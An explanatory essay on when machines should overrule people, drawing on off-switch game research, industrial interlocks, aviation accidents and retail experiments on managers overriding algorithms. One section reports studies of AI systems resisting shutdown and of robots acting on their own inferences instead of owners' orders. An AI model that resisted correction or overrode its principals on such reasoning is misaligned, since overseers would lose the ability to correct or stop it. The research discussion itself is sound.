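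The formula leaves out the reviewer's pay, the cost of delay and any loss from a rejection, which at the circuit-board plant may leave eight lines idle. It also treats all bad proposals alike, so it undervalues a reviewer who misses small errors but reliably spots the ruinous ones. The two rates can also change with the machine. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model checks a good subordinate less, so the catch rate may fall as errors become rare.

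### Should a machine defer to people?

Computer scientists have studied the same problem from the machine's side, mostly because they worry about AI systems that prevent people from switching them off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The human knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for U. The robot's objective is to get her the highest value.

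If the human is perfectly rational, she approves the action exactly when U is not negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is then the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

For the proposal that gains 10 or loses 40, these are 9 and 4, so waiting adds 4, the difference between the values with a perfect reviewer and with none. Δ is never negative, and is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. A robot with these aims would therefore leave its off switch alone even if it were highly confident. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that uncertainty about what the human wants is necessary for this, including when the human's rationality is limited.

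The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They model a person whose approval becomes more likely as U rises but is never certain. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

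Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on what is good for her. But designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Extra uncertainty reduces a robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from, and a scheduler with four hundred orders has an enormous number.

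Even rare human mistakes can make asking worse than not asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. The booking is worth 45 to her on average if she likes the hotel and −5 if she doesn't. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average, while asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. In the review formula, asking adds 0.5c − 40.5v. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking is better.

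This would be reasonable if the assistant's confidence were justified. But Neth objects that designers would then have to get the assistant's initial beliefs about human preferences right, when the off-switch game was attractive because they would not have to specify those preferences correctly in advance. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) likewise shows that programmers' errors in setting up the possible objectives can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

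Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that infers what its owner wants from a series of orders. They prove that when the robot's model of its owner is correct, always obeying is best only if she never gives a wrong order. If she sometimes does, a robot that acts on its inferences does better on average. Its long-run advantage is greater when the owner is less rational, but takes longer to gain because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

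In their simulations, a robot whose model leaves out something the owner cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that follows every order. Suppose the scheduler learns from the planner's corrections but has no data on how tired the crews are. When she cancels a double shift, it can only treat this as a mistake or attribute it to something it does measure, such as overtime pay. It will then discount her corrections about fatigue, which she knows more about than it does. Including irrelevant factors in the model does much less harm, because the robot becomes more obedient and still learns the right preferences eventually.

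Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a factor. The robot obeys its first few orders while checking whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to the action ordered. If they often don't, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when factors were missing and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a machine may sometimes be right to refuse an order, but adds that it can also be wrong, so operators must sometimes be able to reject the refusal.

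In both of these models the human knows everything relevant about her own preferences, and the robot has no private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, which brings the theory closer to a machine that detects patterns people can't see. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows if her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows if the code for the job suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

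| User's system | Code for the older version | Code for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, with an average of 7/4, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Its mistakes with the older code do little harm, and the user can infer from being asked that the code is the newer kind. So the best arrangement can let the machine act alone in some cases, even when the human is perfectly rational and the two share the same goals.

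Garber and colleagues also prove that one party can decide alone without any loss if it already has all the relevant information the other has, or if the other can communicate all of its information. At the circuit-board plant, this supports letting the planner decide if the system can show her everything it has detected, and letting the system decide if engineers can enter everything she knows. Neither condition holds when the system relies on a pattern nobody can put into words and she relies on experience nobody has recorded.

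In one intermediate case, a variation with three versions of the operating system, it is best for the assistant to ask less often when the user has more precise information, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. How often a machine asks for approval is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement works. Better information for the user can even lower the payoff if she draws no conclusion from being asked.

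Tong applies a similar idea to a warehouse. A robot's sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks this kind of grasp has a 30% chance of being hazardous. The grasp is worth −840 to her if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't, so she expects +49 and would approve. A request for review carries a penalty of 100. Since she would approve anyway, the robot gains nothing from asking, so it goes ahead and the stack falls. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she treats the request as a warning and stops the grasp.

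The scheduling system at the circuit-board plant sends the planner a request for approval every morning, so she learns nothing from the request itself. She might have more real authority if the system ran ordinary schedules on its own and sent her only the unusual ones. The plant would then depend on the system to identify the unusual ones, and the system would miss any order whose importance was not in its data.

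All of these models assume that the machine has the same goal as the human, that they interact under known rules, and usually that asking the human has no downside. A commercial scheduler that maximises output per hour has no uncertainty about its objective, and it waits for approval only because engineers built it to wait. The models are more useful for deciding where to put the approval step than for predicting how such software behaves.

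### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes verify a machine's proposal without knowing how it found it or why it works. The clearest examples are in mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could follow. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote out a proof that could be verified by a proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the checker and understands the statement of the theorem can rely on the result without understanding the proof.

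A good order for workers or robots to assemble a product can be much easier to check than to find. Twenty parts can go together in up to 20! orders, or about 2.4 billion billion, though most are physically impossible. An AI system may find a good sequence by using patterns in earlier designs that no engineer has noticed. A simulator then needs to test only twenty steps, checking at each one whether the part can reach its place without hitting another, whether the tool fits, and whether the half-built product stays upright.

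Such a checker has a catch rate near 1 and a false-veto rate near 0 for the faults it models accurately, however strange the proposal looks to a person. Its catch rate for all other faults is 0. A simulator that treats cables as rigid will pass a sequence that traps one, and a simulator with no model of the human body will pass a step that injures the worker's shoulder. Likewise, a correct proof is no use if it proves the wrong theorem. People who use these checks therefore need to understand what the checks cover, but that is much less work than understanding every proposal.

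Checks of this kind cover part of the planner's schedule. Software can test within seconds whether any line has two orders at once and whether every delivery meets its contract. Some scheduling programs can also prove a limit on how much better any other schedule could be. The planner can see whether moving the hospital's order to Thursday breaks the contract, but not why the order was moved. She may have to phone the hospital to find out whether it urgently needs the boards even if the contract allows Thursday.

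Nobody can verify a prediction in this way. To check a warning that a bearing will fail within a month, the plant has to wait or take the machine apart. But it can look at how the last few hundred warnings turned out. The warehouse operator in Tong's model also learns from outcomes. After seeing a few stacks fall, she trusts the robot's fast grasps less, without learning anything about brackets.

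Strategic decisions can't be checked in either of these ways. Suppose an AI system recommends that the company sell its circuit-board business and build battery packs. No simulator can verify this recommendation the way it can verify an assembly sequence, because the result depends on competitors, governments and technologies that nobody can model reliably. The company will make the choice once, wait years for the result, and never see what would have happened otherwise.

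A track record on strategic decisions would also take too long to build. Suppose a machine makes the right choice 80% of the time and a board of directors 70%. Showing that the machine is better would take about 290 decisions from each, by the usual statistical standards of 5% significance and 80% power. A scheduler that makes one decision a day would reach that number in under ten months, but a board that makes two major strategic decisions a year would need 145 years.

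### What follows for each kind of decision

For routine operational decisions, the more accurate party should usually decide, and this will increasingly be the machine. This is reasonable because the choices repeat, the results arrive quickly, and safety interlocks can limit the damage. People still need to set the objective and revise it when the results show that something is missing. They should also be able to intervene when they have information that the system lacks, like the planner who phones the hospital. The plant can then apply Meehl's test to their judgment by recording each override and comparing its result with what the machine's proposal would probably have produced. Planners whose overrides regularly do harm should have less right to override than those whose overrides regularly help.

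Some operational decisions, such as when a plant should vent a toxic gas, are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. The plant needs engineering checks in place beforehand, and the review formula also supports using a human reviewer if she catches enough of the rare disasters and has time to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that oversight should depend on the task, and that careful monitoring can make AI more expensive than a human for work with serious consequences.

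Design decisions suit a division of labour between machines and engineers. The machine can search among shapes or circuits that no engineer would think of, and conventional tools can reject those that fail. Engineers should have the final say over the requirements and over whether the checks are good enough to justify building the design. Their judgement matters most just before an expensive step, such as ordering the masks for a chip. They don't need to understand why a bracket has an odd shape if it survives every load it will meet, but they do need to anticipate those loads, including a passenger kicking it.

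The case for letting people decide is strongest in strategy, because choosing a strategy partly means deciding what the company is trying to achieve and who will bear the losses. Greater accuracy can't settle those questions, and the workers and investors who live with the result need somebody they can hold responsible. People haven't shown that they are good at strategy, however. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl count discussion among experts as part of the informal method that so often lost to fixed rules, and a board meeting is largely such a discussion. The people in Lin and colleagues' experiment fell further behind when they got no immediate feedback, and directors rarely get any for years.

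The directors can still use the machine where it has a track record. A strategy to build battery packs depends on forecasts of battery prices and demand, and the company can compare the machine's past forecasts with those its managers made. The company can also lease one production line for a year before it sells the old business, which gives it some evidence while it can still reverse the decision.

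## Where do machines already overrule people?

Engineers have let machines overrule people in some situations for about two hundred years. The rules of the 1829 Rainhill locomotive trials, for example, required two safety valves on every boiler, one of them out of the driver's reach so that he couldn't hold it shut to get more power. People could rely on the valve because they knew exactly what it would do, even though it responded to far less information than the driver had.

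### How a safety interlock works

Chemical and nuclear plants use safety interlocks, automatic devices that stop or block a process when it crosses a limit, whatever the operator wants. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor must stay below 10 bar. The normal control system holds it near 7 by adjusting the feed and the cooling, and operators can change its settings. The interlock has its own pressure sensor, logic unit and valve, and its only rule is to shut off the feed above 10 bar. A spring closes the valve if the power fails, so a cut cable also stops the feed. After a shutdown, the feed should normally stay off until a person resets the system, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*.

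Plant operators can usually start a safety system but not stop it. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR), includes the principle that operators should not be able to negate a correct safety action. Blocking a necessary shutdown may kill people, which is worse than losing some production to a needless one. Technicians still have to bypass a sensor when they test it, so plants typically protect the bypass with a key or password.

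Engineers separate the interlock from normal control because one fault could otherwise disable both. If both systems used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at 7 bar, the control system would keep feeding the reactor and the interlock would never trip. ONR compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, which can be taken away without interfering with the walk. If removing a device would disrupt normal production, the device is probably part of the control system.

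Many interlocks have three sensors and trip when any two agree. If each has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so voting produces fewer missed dangers and fewer mistaken vetoes than a single sensor would. Voting doesn't help if all three sensors share a fault, such as a blocked pipe.

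The alternative is an alarm that prompts an operator to act. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), credits a basic alarm of this kind with reducing a risk by a factor of at most ten, equivalent to a catch rate of 90%. If a plant relies on an alarm for more than that, HSE classes the alarm and the operator's response together as a full safety system.

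### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a fault in the water supply shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck, letting coolant escape. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, two emergency pumps started automatically two minutes in, as the pressure fell, and injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100.

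The operators at Three Mile Island were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, because they had been trained never to let it fill up. They thought the rising level meant the system had plenty of water, but the reactor was losing coolant, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with a valve stuck open. According to Physics Today, they did not realise their mistake for over four hours.

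The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators had made an error but denied that this was the fundamental cause. BTW Media reports that the operators had done better than the national average in licensing. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, also interrupted emergency injection when a relief valve stuck open, though without damaging the core. More capable people with the same training might well have made the same error.

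If operators had been unable to turn down the pumps, this accident would not have happened, but in other circumstances too much water can damage the plant. The US regulator instead told operators of similar reactors to keep the pumps running until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still turn the pumps down, but only based on a measurement of how close the water was to boiling.

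### Überlingen

TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots usually have to fly the maneuver themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual collision warning, and the main telephone lines were off, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach Zurich. The German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute.

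| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warning: traffic | TCAS warning: traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | – |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS instruction: climb | TCAS instruction: descend; crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS instruction: descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instruction: climb faster | – |

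A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either plane's TCAS instruction, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending. The planes collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev crew's decision was consistent with their flight manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. International procedures at the time left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The BFU agreed in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The two crews also need to choose opposite directions, and even good pilots can choose the same one if they decide separately. If both crews chose at random,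 this would happen half the time.

Aviation officials already had evidence of this danger. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) described another case in which a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. Law was still preparing the bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened.

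The international rules, ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. The British version, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also forbids the controller to change the aircraft's path from the time a pilot reports a TCAS instruction until the conflict is over. Pilots still have the formal right to decide, because ICAO kept a clause preserving their "full authority", but the rules leave them little room to use it.

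Many pilots nevertheless fail to follow TCAS properly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that in a year of European radar data, crews followed only 38% of instructions correctly and moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) shows that timing explains part of this. A crew in level flight that reacts within the expected five seconds needs about 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a test at eight seconds counts it as too slow. But crews often failed to follow instructions to climb or descend even when they had more time. Aircraft passed further apart when crews complied. In a EUROCONTROL survey of 3,800 pilots, the main reason for not complying was that they could see the other traffic, although the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered TCAS. According to 50SkyShades'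 *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because of concern about slow or wrong reactions.

### Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally disagreed about whether software should limit what pilots can do. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the flight computers normally prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity or raising the nose far enough to stall. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near similar limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

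The Airbus approach lets a startled pilot pull back as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without stalling or breaking the aircraft. Boeing's allows for emergencies the designers did not foresee. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Pulling out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity damaged the tail, but they landed safely. Airbus limits might have made that recovery impossible, but they might also have prevented the dive.

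Computers on Airbus aircraft compare three sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2014, two of them froze at nearly the same angle on a Lufthansa A321. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew later disabled this automatic protection by switching off part of the air-data system.

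Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too high, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, most older systems that push the nose down to prevent a stall compare two sensors and do nothing if they disagree. MCAS used only one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly based on that sensor alone.

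On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read 21 degrees too high, and an automated system called MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew did not understand why, because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit seems to have been crucial, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The crew stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface, and they landed safely.

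The next day another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain corrected the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. That crew did cut the power to the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

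The Indonesian investigators' 89 findings also covered pilot training and oversight of the design (Bellamy, 2019), but MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is hard to excuse. The pilots had formal authority over the aircraft and a switch that disabled MCAS, but not enough information or time to use that authority. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than pilots could counteract.

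### Could a learned system have the same authority?

Engineers have mostly accepted a machine's authority when it has a narrow function, can bring about a known safe state, runs on thoroughly tested logic, and is independent of the system it guards. The interlock on the chemical reactor meets all four conditions. MCAS had a narrow function, but a faulty sensor could make it push a healthy aircraft towards the ground. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that Boeing had also assumed pilots would treat a malfunction like any other trim problem.

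The AI scheduler at the hypothetical circuit-board plant fails most of these conditions. There are 8⁴⁰⁰ ways to assign four hundred orders to eight lines, a number with 362 digits, even before anyone chooses the start times. Engineers can test the scheduler on past orders, but those tests cover only a tiny share of what it might do. It also runs the process that a safety system would guard, so it cannot be an independent check on itself. Stopping a line is usually safe, which is a reason to let a separate device do it but doesn't justify giving the scheduler the last word.

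The learning controller at the ENEOS chemical plant in Yokkaichi adjusts only two valves, but ENEOS still kept the older interlocks active, and they can overrule both the software and the operators. It can be innovative because these much simpler interlocks limit the damage if the controller is wrong.

Design agents like Siemens' Fuse have a broader task but a better safe state, because their design files do no harm until somebody manufactures the chip. Fuse's simulators provide tested logic, but they can miss the agent's mistakes if both use the same faulty cell data.

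However, people don't have to write or understand every rule in a safety system. For ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, engineers had a computer calculate the best instruction for millions of combinations of altitude, speed and distance. Because the result is a fixed table for a narrow task, engineers could test it in huge numbers of simulated encounters, and researchers used mathematical proofs to find cases where its advice was unsafe. A learned system could qualify in the same way if it stayed fixed after testing, but a scheduler that retrains every week would need new evidence each time.

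### When stopping is dangerous

The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down when its core was damaged. Nuclear fuel still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, so pumps must keep running to cool it. An aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop. In batch chemical plants, the right emergency shutdown depends on the stage of the process (Margetts, 1987). Stopping the stirrer may be harmless before the ingredients react but cause dangerous overheating afterwards.

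The earlier formula for the value of a review assumed that rejecting a proposal costs nothing. If stopping loses S, a review adds:

(1 − p)(L − S)c − p(G + S)v

As before, a proposal is good with probability p. A good proposal gains G and a bad one loses L, while c is the catch rate and v is the false-veto rate. S is the loss from each stop. For the earlier proposal that gains 10 or loses 40, the reviewer who makes few mistakes adds 2.35 if S is zero, but nothing once S reaches about 20. The same calculation applies to an interlock, which also does harm when it stops something needlessly.

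At the circuit-board plant, an emergency stop that halts the conveyor through the soldering oven leaves the boards inside to burn. A better stop blocks new boards and keeps the conveyor moving until the oven is empty. Engineers can write this sequence in advance for an oven. Writing one is harder for an AI agent that is changing the schedules, machine settings and parts deliveries of eight lines at once, because stopping the agent halfway may leave some lines on the new plan and others on the old. The plant needs a complete earlier plan it can return to, and people or simpler software able to run it.

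## How good are people at overruling the machine?

People who can overrule a machine do it well in some cases and badly in others, unlike a safety interlock, which trips at the same pressure every time. The value of their review depends on the share of bad proposals they stop (the catch rate) and the share of good ones they stop (the false-veto rate). Factories rarely publish either figure. The best evidence comes from retailers, warehouses and software companies, which record what the machine proposed and what people did with it, and often learn the result within weeks.

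### When managers overrule an algorithm

A US retailer of car parts used an algorithm to flag slow-selling products for removal from its stores. Its merchants, the buyers who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the algorithm's choices. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial in which researchers randomly chose stores where the company would follow these overrides and others where it would ignore them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

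For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The algorithm relied heavily on past sales, which a new part doesn't have. The merchants could ask suppliers which parts were selling, and they told the researchers they did this all the time. Manufacturers know before the retailer sees any demand, because dealerships handle the replacement parts while a car is under warranty and buy them straight from the manufacturers. For older parts, the algorithm had years of sales to learn from, and the merchants mostly made its choices worse. The retailer stocked far more old parts than new ones, so the overrides lost money overall.

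A later experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared an inventory algorithm running by itself with the same algorithm after merchants had adjusted its demand forecasts. The adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average. These merchants may have done better because they corrected one of the algorithm's inputs instead of vetoing its decision, but the two experiments differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that correcting inputs is better.

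The merchants' adjustments also raised profit much more on some products than on others. In Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, about 97% of the net gain came from the most profitable fifth of products. The merchants could have ignored the other 14,000 or so and lost only about 3% of the gain. For some of the less profitable products, the adjustments reduced profit. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecast for 79% of the less profitable half and 82% of the more profitable half.

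The appendix also gives a condition for when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

The adjustment always adds some noise, Var(η). It reduces the total variance only if it tends to offset the algorithm's error enough that Cov(ε, η) is below −½Var(η). A merchant who knows something useful can therefore still make the forecast worse if she also adjusts it on hunches. In this experiment, Var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the adjustments met this condition and cut the variance by about 1,768.

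Neither experiment reports how often merchants made each type of mistake. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM magazine article by four accounting researchers, counts both at a car-parts retailer where a model recommended which of nearly half a million parts each store should stock. In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all cases they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved. If all the unnecessary overrides replaced good recommendations, the managers had a false-veto rate of about 47% and a catch rate of about 50%, roughly what they would have achieved by deciding each case with a coin toss.

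The managers did better than these averages when a part was new or its demand was volatile, which is where one would expect people to help. In those cases they were slightly more likely to override the model, and they anticipated changes in sales better than it did. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the same research, adds that generalist analysts made better decisions than specialists who worked only on choosing the stores' stock. The specialists presumably knew the task better, but overrides were more valuable when analysts could get more varied information that the model did not have.

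### Incentives, habits and misread evidence

Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners. Managers overrode the model about as often for these stores as for company-owned ones, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores set stock below the model's recommendation, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more parts, and managers gave in to them.

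The researchers count these overrides as bad decisions because the parts would probably have sold, but an owner who is short of cash might disagree. Part of what looks like poor judgement is a conflict over whose money is tied up in the parts, which a more accurate model would not resolve. FM magazine suggests that the retailer could sell on consignment, so that owners pay for a part only once a customer has bought it.

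Managers at the fashion retailer Zara had no such conflict, because their pay rose with the revenue they generated. They overruled good advice mostly out of habit. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied software that recommended prices for Zara's clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sales of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed only 61% of its recommendations, and managers of franchise countries followed 46%.

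Before Zara had the software, managers usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software recommended prices to maximize revenue, which sometimes meant keeping the price up and leaving some clothes unsold. Its median recommendation was not to cut the price at all that week, while the median cut that managers made was about 20%. Managers were still following their old rule, overruling the software more often and departing further from its price the longer the stock would last at its current rate of sale.

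Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue they had earned as a share of the stock's full-price value, which made no clear difference. A year later it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share among managers of Zara's own shops. It rose by about 15 points among those who had followed the fewest recommendations, but fell by nearly 5 among those who had followed the most. Zara made these changes everywhere at once and not in a randomised trial, so other causes are possible. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who more often departed from the advice earned less revenue, but a difficult market might have both reduced a manager's revenue and given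 them more reason to cut prices.

Managers can also misread the evidence. If a supermarket sells out of its 20 boxes of strawberries by noon, its records show 20 sales even if 30 customers wanted one. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes a European supermarket chain where software proposed orders of fresh food and managers could change them. Managers cut about 15% of the proposed orders when a product had not recently run out, and about 21% when it had. Cutting an order soon after a product ran out made another shortage more likely. In a simulation, blocking these cuts reduced shortages without adding much to inventory costs.

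The managers at the car-parts retailer did, to a small extent, intervene more where the software was weakest. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk about a field experiment with store managers, describes the opposite pattern, which the speaker calls a "compliance trap". Managers overruled the algorithm most when demand was stable and the algorithm was accurate. When demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement would have been most valuable, they tended to go along with it, probably because the decision was hard for them too.

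### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, get instructions from software about which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and has a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For instance, six items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, which takes a while to find by hand.

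Alibaba responded by changing the software to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and to assign some of those packages a larger box from the start. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, the experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. For the packages the new software targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and packing took 4.5% less time. Even the clumsy overrides had helped show that the old algorithm, designed to fill boxes as tightly as possible, did not account for the people packing them.

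Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tried to predict which overrides would do harm. Its pricing algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who each follow a small part of the fashion market, can replace it with a larger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these human discounts affected about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue during the study period.

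Huelden and colleagues ran two randomised experiments in which Zalando secretly blocked some of its managers' discounts. The researchers first ranked the discounts by their likely profit margin compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment blocked only discounts from the worse half of this ranking, because Zalando wanted to limit the risk. The second blocked all discounts in the treated group. The effects below are for products that managers wanted to discount.

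| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | Part of a range of about 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Discounts blocked | Predicted worse half | All |
| Prices | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% looks so large partly because the managers' discounts had probably left little profit to compare it with. The second experiment gives a fairer picture of the managers' work as a whole, and there their good and bad discounts roughly cancelled out. When Huelden and colleagues split the discounts by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but the result was too uncertain to count as a finding in this experiment. Two weeks may also be too short to show the full benefit of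 selling off clothes before the season ends.

Zalando's managers had useful knowledge of fashion trends, which change too fast for the algorithm to learn from past sales. They could also make large price changes that the algorithm's safety limits blocked. But they gave each product the same discount in every country, because nobody could choose separate prices for so many products in so many markets. A dress that sold poorly in one country and well in another would then be discounted in both.

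A company could use such a ranking to allow good overrides and block bad ones. Software would then determine when managers could overrule software, and managers would have the final say only where a forecast showed they were likely to be right. This could make the company more money on average, but it would also tend to block a manager who had noticed that the forecast itself was wrong.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

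Most of these managers intervened too much. They had set prices or chosen stock themselves before the software arrived, and they had strong opinions about it. In other jobs people intervene too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. People may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm.

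Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a usually reliable computer that prompted them when something needed their attention. When it failed to prompt them, they missed about 41% of the events, although their other instruments showed them correctly. Participants who had only the instruments missed about 3% of the same events.

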